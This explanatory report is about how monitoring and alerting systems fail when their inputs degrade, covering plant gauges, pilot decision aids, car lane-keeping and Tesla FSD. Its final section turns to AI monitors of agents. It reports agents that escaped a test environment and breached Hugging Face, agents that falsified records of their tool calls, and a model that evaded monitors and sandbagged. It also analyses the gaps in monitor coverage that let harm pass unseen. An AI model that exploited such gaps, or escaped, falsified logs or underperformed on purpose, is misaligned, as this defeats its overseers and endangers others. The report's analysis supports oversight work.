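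Part of the explanation is that calculating a rate of change amplifies noise. Suppose a level gauge in a tank 10 metres high has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, which is negligible for the level itself, and the errors are independent from one reading to the next. A rate calculated from two readings a minute apart then has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 centimetres a minute, or 85 centimetres an hour. If the tank has an area of 500 square metres, that is an error of 424 cubic metres an hour in the calculated inflow. With a true inflow of 550 cubic metres an hour, the line on the graphic will swing widely while the level reading beside it hardly moves. Using readings ten minutes apart reduces the error to 42 cubic metres an hour, but the operator then sees the average rate over the past ten minutes instead of the current rate.

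The NRC warns against applying these results directly to real control rooms. Most participants were students with little training, the processes were very simple, and the noise was often unrealistic. Professional operators know their plant better and have more instruments to compare, but they also have far more to monitor. The NRC recommends designing functional graphics to handle bad inputs rather than giving them up, because other research has found them effective, especially in unexpected events.

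### Showing pilots how confident the system is

In all of these experiments, people had to judge the quality of the information themselves. A system could instead display its confidence and update it as conditions change. The aim is trust calibration, which means people rely on the system more when it is more likely to be right.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 flight instructors in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other 15 saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

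The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The recovery for ice on the tail can be nearly the opposite of the recovery for ice on the wings, so persisting with the wrong one makes the situation worse.

This is good evidence that displaying confidence can improve people's actions as well as their beliefs. However, the comparison was with a single figure for overall reliability, and the decision aid was for one task. Whether the same display would help after a sensor failure depends on whether the displayed confidence falls when the input fails.

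Suppose a decision aid shows high confidence in half of all cases and low confidence in the other half. It is right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 50% when it is low, or 70% overall. A pilot working without it is right 65% of the time in both halves, so the pilot does best by following the aid when its confidence is high and using personal judgement when it is low. Now suppose a sensor fails, and the aid is right only 30% of the time in the high-confidence cases. It still displays high confidence in those cases because the failed sensor sends plausible values.

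| What the pilot does | Correct with good sensors | Correct after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 65% | 65% |
| Always follows the aid | 70% | 40% |
| Follows it only when displayed confidence is high | 77.5% | 47.5% |

When the sensors work well, the display raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 77.5%. After the sensor failure, the display is badly calibrated, so a pilot who uses it exactly as intended does worse than one who ignores it.

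The benefit also depends on the person having a better alternative when confidence is low. If this pilot were right only 45% of the time without the aid, following the aid would still be the best choice even when it was right only 50% of the time. The low-confidence display could then be useful only as a warning to watch the result closely and be ready to change the response, as McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were. There may be no time for that if the hazard leaves only a few seconds to respond.

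### Alarms with more than one level

A graded alarm is a simpler form of confidence display. It might give a warning when a hazard is likely and a caution when one is only possible, instead of the same alert for everything above a threshold. In 10,000 periods, the single-level alarm described earlier gives 95 true alerts and 198 false ones, and misses 5 hazards, so 32% of its alerts are real. In a graded version that works well at first, a noisy sensor could later weaken the evidence for half of the hazards that used to produce warnings, so that they produce only cautions.

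| Alert | Real hazards | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, good sensors | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Caution, good sensors | 15 | 178 | 8% |
| Warning, noisy sensor | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Caution, noisy sensor | 55 | 178 | 24% |

When the sensors work properly, the alert grades help an operator decide what to do first. A warning justifies immediate action, and a caution justifies a quick check.

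An operator who sees that more than 90% of cautions are false might stop checking them. With good sensors, that operator would miss 20 of 100 hazards, including the 5 that trigger no alert. With the noisy sensor, the operator would miss 60. A test that counted any alert as a detection would not show this difference, because in both cases the system alerts for 95 hazards and gives the same total number of alerts. Grading alerts therefore creates a new way for a partial sensor failure to do harm, unless the system also shows that it can no longer separate likely hazards from merely possible ones.

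These numbers assume that operators ignore every caution. If they check every one, the noisy sensor takes up more of their time but doesn't make them miss more hazards. A fair experiment with graded alarms should therefore give people another task that competes for their attention, let them learn what each grade normally means, and only then degrade a sensor.

### Advice from AI assistants

Recent research on control rooms has moved from displays to AI tools that recommend actions. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) tested one such tool in a simulated control room. The tool improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but their awareness of the plant could decline as they came to depend on its guidance. Following the guidance works when the tool's inputs are good, but when a sensor fails, operators need that awareness to recognise that the guidance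 no longer fits the plant.

In a thesis from Polytechnique Montréal, Ung (2025) examined this problem in alarm floods, when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. The thesis includes three studies of AI tools that help operators interpret the alarms and find the underlying fault. For the first, Ung developed PER4Mance, an openly available simulator based on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard model of a chemical plant. Ung concludes that such tools can improve performance and decisions but carry risks when the AI gives incorrect recommendations.

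It is hard for operators to check a tool's recommendation during an alarm flood, because they are using the tool to avoid reading every alarm. A failed sensor makes checking even harder, since the tool and the alarms may both rely on its bad reading and therefore agree.

In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) point out that appropriate reliance requires people to form the right level of trust at the start and to adjust it when the system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. After months in which an assistant has usually been right, a small "low confidence" label may not be enough to change an operator's well-founded habit of relying on it.

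Operators can also stop noticing a continuous display. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose watching for signs of poorly calibrated trust and intervening when they appear, instead of relying only on continuous information about the system. For example, if a person keeps using an automatic function in conditions where it performs badly, the system would prompt the person to reconsider. In related work, Okamura and Yamada found that every cue they tried improved calibration compared with no cue.

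This approach suits sensor failures the system has detected. It could prompt an operator who keeps following an alarm after one of its inputs has failed, without prompting one who has already switched to another instrument. It cannot help with an undetected failure, because the system would still classify the operator's reliance as appropriate.

### Taking over from degraded automation

Even operators who know what has failed may struggle to do the work themselves. The NRC describes two reasons from its research on automation. Operators who depend on a reliable system may monitor it less, especially when busy, and so notice late that it is getting worse. They may also have lost track of what the automation was doing, and so have to work out the state of the plant while taking over the automation's tasks. Both problems tend to grow as automation becomes more reliable.

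Roth and O'Hara observed nuclear crews successfully take over from a failed computer system while training with new computer-based emergency procedures on a full-scale simulator. The system collected data, checked its quality, worked through the logic of each step and tracked the crew's place. It allowed one or two people to carry out procedures that had previously needed three. When it failed during a simulated disturbance, the crews returned to paper procedures and conventional displays, and three people shared the work again.

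The failure came early in the scenario, and the crews had everything they needed for the older method. A later failure would have been a harder test, because the crews would have had to find their place in the paper procedure and catch up on the evidence behind earlier steps. A plant that had reduced its staff because the computer needed only one operator would have no third person to call on.

According to the NRC's review, operators control a process less accurately and less stably as data delays increase, and they rely more on prediction than on feedback. Suppose an operator opens a valve, sees no change because the reading is 30 seconds old, and opens it further. By the time the effect of the first adjustment appears, the second may already have opened the valve too far. Waiting for the reading to update would avoid this, but an operator who doesn't know about the delay has no reason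 to wait.

Sometimes no alarm prompts operators to take over from an automatic system. The NRC analysed the digital system that controls water flow to the steam generators at one plant. In one failure, a false signal that the main computer has failed stops automatic control of a valve, and operators have to control it by hand. A message appears on the equipment's own displays, but no alarm sounds, so operators who know how to control the valve could still begin too late.

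Shen and Neyens studied drivers whose support systems failed at different levels of automation, and the NRC cites their work as evidence that people recover less easily from a failure when the automation was doing more of the work. A notice of reduced confidence may therefore need to arrive earlier in a highly automated car than in one where the driver is still steering.

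## Whether driver-assistance systems tell drivers when they cannot see

A car can warn its driver early of reduced confidence only if it detects that its view of the road has become too poor. Detecting this is harder in fog or glare than when a camera breaks, because fog and glare leave the camera working.

### A working camera with too little to see

In fog, a camera's pictures no longer contain enough information to drive by, but standard fault checks don't detect the problem. A timeout detects a dead camera, but a camera in fog keeps sending pictures on time. Range checks and frozen-value checks find nothing wrong because every pixel correctly records the light that reached the lens. A second camera would agree with the first because the fog affects both.

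How much information is enough depends on the task. Fog reduces the contrast between a dark car and its background roughly exponentially with distance. If the visibility *V* is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, then at distance *d*

remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

If the software needs 20% of the contrast to recognise a car, it will do so at 0.54 *V*, or 54 metres when the visibility is 100 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 50 kilometres an hour, which takes 37 metres, but not from 100, which takes 106 metres.

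Even when the camera has a clear view of the road, worn markings can prevent it from detecting the lane. The system may still detect the vehicle ahead, so the driver needs a separate status for each function.

A vehicle has several ways to estimate how well it can see.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, blur and overexposed areas in the picture | Fog, dirt or glare | A snowy field also has little contrast |
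| The distance at which the software first recognises objects | A shrinking view | An empty road provides no objects to recognise |
| The software's confidence in each lane line or object | Worn or hidden markings | The software can be confident and wrong in unfamiliar conditions |
| A classifier trained on pictures of fog, dust and glare | Conditions like those in its training | It may miss conditions that were rare in training |
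| Disagreement with radar or a map | A car or lane that the camera missed | Radar has false echoes, and maps go out of date |

When a driver-assistance system detects that it cannot see well, it can grey out the lane lines on the dashboard, show a message, sound a chime, slow the car down or hand control back to the driver. Like the confidence display that McGuirl and Sarter tested, these signals help only if they change when the system's view gets worse.

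### Testing a lane-keeping display on the road

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, tested whether lane keeping assist shows drivers when it cannot detect lane markings. The system steers a car back when it drifts towards the edge of its lane, and its display shows whether it detects the markings. They cite industry figures that 86% of American vehicles of model year 2023 had it, up from 1.4% of model year 2015. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so outsiders can record the status sent to the display but not what the system detects internally.

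The researchers analysed 39,800 seconds of driving, about 11 hours, in 13 models from three manufacturers: Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. The recordings came from a collection of difficult drives, so the results do not describe an average journey. For each second they had three signals:

- **Displayed status:** whether the car reported the lane as detected or not detected.
- **Third-party confidence:** whether a separate windscreen camera running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, had a confidence below 0.5 in the lane line.
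- **Driver's steering:** whether the driver turned the wheel unusually hard within the next three seconds.

None of these is a reliable record of whether the markings were hard to see. The researchers therefore used a latent-class model, a method that medical researchers developed to estimate the error rates of several imperfect diagnostic tests when no test is definitive. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the eight possible combinations of the three signals occurs.
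2. Assume that every second belongs to one of two hidden classes, degraded or not degraded. Guess the share of degraded seconds and, for each signal, how often it indicates trouble in each class. That makes seven numbers.
3. Use those numbers to calculate, for each combination, the probability that the second was degraded.
4. Use these probabilities to improve the seven numbers, and repeat until they stop changing.

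The method can work without a known answer because signals with independent errors should agree more often than chance only if they respond to the same underlying condition. For a degraded second, the probability of any combination of the three signals is the product of their individual probabilities.

The model estimated that 13% of seconds were degraded. The car's displayed status was "not detected" in 47% of those seconds (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%), and the third-party camera had low confidence in 80%. In the other seconds, the displayed status was "not detected" 16% of the time, and the third-party camera had low confidence 1% of the time. The table applies these rounded rates to 10,000 seconds and omits the steering signal.

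| Displayed status | Third-party confidence | Degraded seconds | Other seconds | Chance that the second was degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | High | 138 | 7,235 | 2% |
| Detected | Low | 551 | 73 | 88% |
| Not detected | High | 122 | 1,378 | 8% |
| Not detected | Low | 489 | 14 | 97% |

When the two disagree, the model's output nearly always matches the third-party camera. By the model's estimate, the cars also gave many false alerts, since only 30% of their "not detected" reports fell in degraded seconds.

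Because drivers are more likely to notice a whole episode than a single second, Yang and colleagues counted stretches of at least two seconds in which the third-party confidence stayed low. The display never changed to "not detected" in half of these stretches. When it did change, the median delay was zero seconds, so the display usually either reported the problem at once or did not report it at all.

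### Differences between makes

| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Seconds analysed | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| Degraded seconds reported (95% interval) | 46% (20–67%) | 44% (33–63%) | 79% (75–89%) |
| Low-confidence episodes with no report | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| "Not detected" reports that fell in degraded seconds | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Seconds per hour with "detected" shown and low third-party confidence | 271 | 209 | 37 |

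Honda's result suggests that a production car can report much more than the other makes did, but it comes from a single model on its own set of routes. The makes also record their status differently. The Honda broadcasts a probability, which the researchers converted into "detected" or "not detected" at 0.5, the same cut-off they used for the third-party camera. This conversion could explain part of the Honda's better agreement.

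The displays also did not respond consistently to the condition of the road. On faded markings, Hyundai and Honda cars reported "not detected" more often than on clear ones, as they should. Toyotas did so less often, in 21% of seconds against 31%. They lost the markings about as often as on clear roads, but the status apparently returned to "detected" sooner. In a steady state,

share of time "not detected" = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate)

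where the loss rate is the chance per second of changing to "not detected" and the recovery rate is the chance of changing back. A display that loses the lane for one second in every ten has the same share as one that loses it for a minute in every ten, although the minute-long loss is a very different problem for the driver. A test should therefore report how often losses begin and how long they last.

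### What happened to the car in silent seconds

Yang and colleagues call a second "silent" if the display showed "detected" while the third-party confidence was low. In 78% of silent seconds, the driver was steering, mostly through sharp turns at low speed. The other 22% are more worrying because the driver was leaving the steering to the system. The researchers inferred this from a light grip on the wheel, using a torque threshold they checked against Toyota's record of when the system was steering.

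In these cases, the car's position in its lane varied much more over the next three seconds than when the display showed "detected" and the third-party confidence was high.

| Over the next three seconds, driver not in control | Both signals good | Silent second |
|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation of lane position | 4.2 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Car moved more than 50 cm sideways | 6% | 46% |
| Same, on straight road only | 3% | 36% |

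The researchers estimated the extra variation at 5.4 centimetres, or about 60%, after adjusting for speed, the curve of the road and the vehicle model.

This does not show that the lack of a warning caused the movement, because poor markings could make the car wander whatever the display shows. The researchers compared seconds with degraded signals and no warning to seconds in which both signals were good. To measure a warning's effect, they would have to compare the seconds without a warning to equally degraded seconds in which the display did change.

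The lane position readings also come from the third-party camera and are noisier when its confidence is low, so some of the apparent movement could be measurement error. The researchers point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the camera had low confidence in those silent seconds as well. Matching precise satellite positions to a detailed map would show how much of the movement was real.

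### How far to trust the third-party camera

The 47% figure depends almost entirely on the third-party camera. In a direct count, without the model, the cars reported "not detected" in 45% of the seconds when that camera had low confidence. If that camera performs poorly where the car's own camera does not, the display will appear to miss problems that the car never had. This could well have happened at low speeds and in sharp bends, because the third-party camera's confidence was low much more often there, and most silent seconds with the driver in control were in sharp turns.

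The model also assumes that the three signals make their errors independently. Two cameras looking at the same road could easily be wrong together, for example when a line of tar looks like a lane marking. The assumption cannot be tested with these data, because the eight combinations provide only seven independent proportions and the model needs all of them to estimate its seven numbers.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the errors of the two cameras correlated at 25%, 50% and 100% of the largest possible amount. The share of degraded seconds that the displays reported became 42%, 39% and 45%. Honda's share fell to as little as 58% but stayed the highest. Correlated errors would therefore make the displays look better than they are, while a third-party camera with weaknesses of its own would make them look worse. Checking a sample of the video by eye would show which effect is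 larger.

### The American investigation of Tesla

The lane-keeping study measured seconds without an alert but did not count crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in response to crashes. It covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to watch the road and intervene.

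NHTSA opened the investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The agency examined whether Full Self-Driving (FSD) reacted properly to poor visibility.

By the time NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the question to whether the car detects that it cannot see well and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents still to analyse. The upgrade made the case an engineering analysis, which the agency must complete before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine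 crashes* (2026).

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. On 27 June 2024, it submitted its report of a fatal crash from November 2023, and the next day it began developing an update to the detection software.

NHTSA reports that in the crashes it has reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a safety defect. It writes that the data "raise concerns" about both the original and the updated software, and its later letter to Tesla calls the problem an "alleged defect".

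The figures do not give a failure rate, because the 3.2 million vehicles are those the investigation covers, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD drives through fog or glare, or how often it warns the driver and nothing goes wrong. The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

### The intervals that the regulator wants measured

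NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. A car can often deal with rain by using its wipers, darkness by using its headlights, and glare by adjusting the camera's exposure, but it has no similar way to deal with fog or airborne dust.

For conditions in which FSD hands control to the driver, the agency asks Tesla for these intervals:

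| From | To |
|---|---|
| The obscuring condition first comes into view | The system recognises it |
| The system recognises it | The system decides to stay engaged or disengage |
| The system first detects it | The driver gets an alert |
| The driver gets an alert | The system disengages |

It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before the driver-assistance system disengages. For each crash, it asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

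Together, these measurements would show how much of the available time the car uses before the driver can act. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, when a dust cloud comes into view 180 metres ahead. The car will reach the cloud in six seconds. If it takes four seconds to recognise the cloud and another second to alert the driver, the driver has one second left. A test that measured only the time from recognition to alert would record a delay of only one second and miss the four seconds the car took to recognise the cloud.

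NHTSA also asks Tesla to sort the alerts in each crash into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". Degradation in the last category goes unreported to the driver, because the system registers the problem but does not alert them.

The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it requests any study of the effect on drivers. A quieter alert might be sensible if the old one often sounded unnecessarily, but drivers who are not looking at the screen could miss it. The agency asks about the same trade-off in the detection software, including its counts of correct and false detections and whether efforts to reduce false braking made it miss more real cases.

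### Tesla's position and later developments

Tesla's main public response is that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. Its own analysis found that the updated detection software, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six, and it does not mean that the update would have prevented the three.

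According to NHTSA, Tesla also claimed in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The agency has asked for the test results and for the software and hardware versions that use the method. Even if it works as Tesla claims, it would not help a camera see through dense fog or dust.

Much of Tesla's case is not public. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its account of FSD in reduced visibility confidential, including its analysis of how effective the system is. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another response has no public version. One internal document, "Radar Saves Us", is known only by its title, but NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone.

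The July letter also lists public statements that could lead drivers to overestimate the system. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether each statement is accurate. A driver who believes them has less reason to take over when visibility falls, especially if the display gives no warning.

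Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still describes the case as an engineering analysis and lists no recall resulting from it. The article was written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. They have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash adds nothing yet to the evidence on degradation detection.

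### What the rules require

Existing rules on telling drivers that a system is unavailable deal mainly with failures. The American standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including those caused solely by an obstructed sensor. If the system finds one, or reduces its performance below the standard's requirements, it must show the driver a warning symbol. As adopted in 2024, the standard applies to new cars from September 2029. The United States has no equivalent standard for lane keeping.

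In Europe, UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking and EU Regulation 2021/646 on emergency lane keeping require a warning when a failure prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, also requires the system to notify the driver when it detects that it has reached its design limits.

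These duties all depend on the system detecting its own impairment, so none of them produces a warning when a car fails to detect that glare has hidden the road. A stricter rule could require the display to report at least a minimum share of the time driven with degraded sensing, and to do so within a maximum delay after the obscuring condition appears. To enforce it, regulators would need an independent way to measure visibility, such as a test track with controlled fog and road markings of known wear.

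## AI monitors with incomplete inputs

An AI monitor is a model that examines records and raises alerts. The records can describe bank payments, patients or network traffic, but much recent work concerns monitors that watch other AI systems. AI companies use these monitors to check agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or web browser. A monitor that never receives an agent's records raises no alert about them, just as a car that fails to recognise glare gives its driver no warning. Anyone who sees only the alerts cannot tell unexamined work from work that the monitor examined and passed.

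### What an AI monitor receives

A monitor of agents has up to four main inputs. Action logs list the commands an agent gave and the files it changed. Tool results contain what the agent's tools returned, such as the text of a web page. Messages pass between the agent, its users and other agents. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which many models work through a problem before they act.

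| Degraded input | What reaches the monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | Nothing for some actions | A computer restarts and loses part of the log |
| Truncated context | Part of a long record | A day's work exceeds the amount of text the monitor can process |
| Late record | Everything, but after the action | The monitor examines each transcript overnight |
| Unmonitored workload | Nothing for a whole category of work | A company connects its coding agents to the monitor but not its test runs |
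| False record | A plausible account of something that did not happen | An agent alters the logged command |
| Uninformative reasoning | Normal-looking text that does not reveal the agent's plan | The model works out the plan without writing it down |

Late records are common because much of this monitoring takes place after the work is done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes monitors that check transcripts of agents' past actions and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers, who decide how to respond. An alert the next morning counts as missed if the agent has already deleted a database, but it is still useful if the harm takes several days to develop.

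### Counting the actions nobody examined

Suppose a monitor is responsible for 10,000 actions and flags 20, but received no logs for 1,500. A report of "20 flags in 10,000 actions" implies that the other 9,980 looked harmless. An accurate report would have three lines:

- 20 actions flagged
- 8,480 actions examined and not flagged
- 1,500 actions not examined

The monitor's coverage is 85%. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions it examines, and *g* is the share of all harmful actions that fall in the gap, then

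overall detection = 0.9 × (1 − g)

| Harmful actions in the gap | Overall detection |
|---|---|
| 15% (spread evenly) | 76.5% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

The monitor's performance and coverage are the same in every row. Only the location of the harm differs, and nobody can determine where the harm is from the examined actions alone.

The three-line report also helps reviewers decide where to look next. Suppose they confirm that 9 of the 20 flagged actions were harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, the 8,500 it examined contained about 10, so about one remains among the 8,480 it passed. If harmful actions are equally common among the 1,500 unexamined actions, those contain about 1.8. An unexamined action is therefore about ten times as likely to be harmful as one the monitor passed.

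If the missing logs turn up later, reviewers can check a sample of the actions, but they can't do this if the actions were never recorded. If reviewers check a random 300 of the 1,500 actions and find no harm, there could still be as many as about 13 harmful actions among the other 1,200, at the 95% confidence level.

Small gaps in a monitor's coverage matter more when an agent takes many actions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper critical of relying on monitors, calculates that with 99% coverage, an agent that takes 100 independent actions has a 63% chance of at least one falling in the gap. But a harmful plan often needs several steps, and the monitor has to catch only one of them. If each of three steps had an independent 76.5% chance of detection, the whole plan would go unnoticed only 1.3% of the time.

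Both calculations assume that gaps are scattered at random. But a gap often includes a whole category of work, so every step of a plan can fall inside it. An overall coverage figure can hide this. A company that examines 99.9% of 10 million coding actions and none of the 100,000 actions in its test runs has overall coverage of 98.9%.

### The monitoring gap in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work rather than research workloads.

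*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. The paper uses the case to show that high coverage in one category of activity can leave an important gap in another.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face production system on 11 July, just over three days later. Even if a monitor had taken a day to report the escape, operators would have had two days to stop the test before the extraction.

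OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. The company made this estimate after it knew what the attack looked like. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters objects that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from producing usable alerts across millions. If a monitor falsely flags one harmless record in 1,000, it will produce 1,000 false flags for every million harmless records.

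Better coverage might not have been enough, because other tools had already raised alerts but the tests had continued. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to agents in the same type of test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to halt the tests, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

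The records were also incomplete when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the record of their tool calls. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may concern different records, so it is unclear how much false data a live monitor would have received.

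OpenAI has since set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of the GPT-6 Astra model, describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories" in internal work with Astra and similar models. A trajectory is the complete record of an agent's work on a task, including its written reasoning. The company also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. These statements describe which records the monitors receive, but not how much of the harm in those records the monitors catch.

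Anthropic's monitoring has had gaps similar to OpenAI's. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed all calls by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

### Monitors tested with partial records

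Several studies have measured how missing one kind of input affects a monitor's performance. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, also found that monitors given the agent's written reasoning were more effective than those given only its actions.

These results suggest adding a fourth line to the coverage report, "examined without reasoning". If the 1,500 actions in the example had arrived without their reasoning instead of not arriving at all, overall detection at METR's catch rates would be 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 52%, or about 76%, assuming harm is spread evenly across actions. Detection would be 80% if every action were examined with its reasoning, and 68% if the 1,500 were not examined at all.

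How much a monitor's score drops without the agent's reasoning also depends on the agent. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that repeat part of their internal calculation several times before writing each piece of text. Monitors given only the actions generally scored much lower than monitors given the reasoning. On one task involving legal judgements, the action-only score for the smaller of two models fell from 93% with four repetitions to 32% with eight, while the score for the larger model rose from 96% to 99%.

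Arike, Moreno and colleagues found that current monitors often perform better with less information about an agent's reasoning and actions, possibly because longer records contain more irrelevant text. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on records of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short sessions predicted this. A monitor can therefore fail to use a complete record, so a coverage figure should count long records separately until someone has tested the monitor on them.

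Improving a monitor does not help when its inputs lack the decisive fact. Suppose an agent is about to email a customer list to an address, and only the company directory shows whether the address belongs to a colleague or an outsider. If nobody has looked it up, the agent's record is the same in both cases. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that until the fact that distinguishes two situations appears in the inputs, every monitor is equally likely to raise an alert in both, so it can do no better than guessing. The solution is a separate check that looks up the fact before the action goes ahead.

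*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) takes a similar approach to judging an agent's work afterwards. Its AI judge can look up the agent's reasoning, its code and the screens it was shown. If the agent's account gives little detail, the judge is instructed to examine the screens and infer nothing from the omissions. The paper also tests the effect of removing inputs by using two restricted judges, one without access to the reasoning and code and one with access to little else.

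Full records also help investigators find out why an agent failed. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark in which investigators' tools were up to about 75% better at identifying the cause with full records than with records of outputs alone.

### When written reasoning stops being informative

Written reasoning can stop being useful to a monitor while still arriving on time and in the right format. Neither a timeout nor a check for missing text would detect this. The closest sensor fault is a tank gauge whose readings are plausible but no longer track the level.

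OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, and it believes the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

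The decline also appears in standard monitorability evaluations, not only in tests that encourage evasion. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes this finding from Astra's system card, its detailed safety document. The Stack quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

The reasons are disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, so part of its reasoning is never expressed in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the original report of this caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design.

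Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a company rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind and will keep reporting monitorability results. Charnock and colleagues describe a technical error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the written reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

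A drop in flags is harder to interpret when a model's reasoning is less informative. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Suppose the predecessor misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80% of cases, producing 80 flags. Astra's 40 flags would then represent 50 cases if the monitor still caught 80%, but about 77 if Astra's reasoning contained nothing useful to the monitor and the catch rate fell to METR's 52%.

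This is only an illustration, because METR tested other models and the simulation's flags may not depend as much on written reasoning. OpenAI's other evaluations also found that Astra respects security boundaries better, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. To find out how much, testers would need to plant misbehaviour and measure the catch rate separately for each model.

### Applying the practice of older alerting systems

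Engineers have long designed aircraft, reactors and fire alarms to report lost inputs. Few AI studies have tested the same measures, so what follows is inference except where it names a study or a company's practice.

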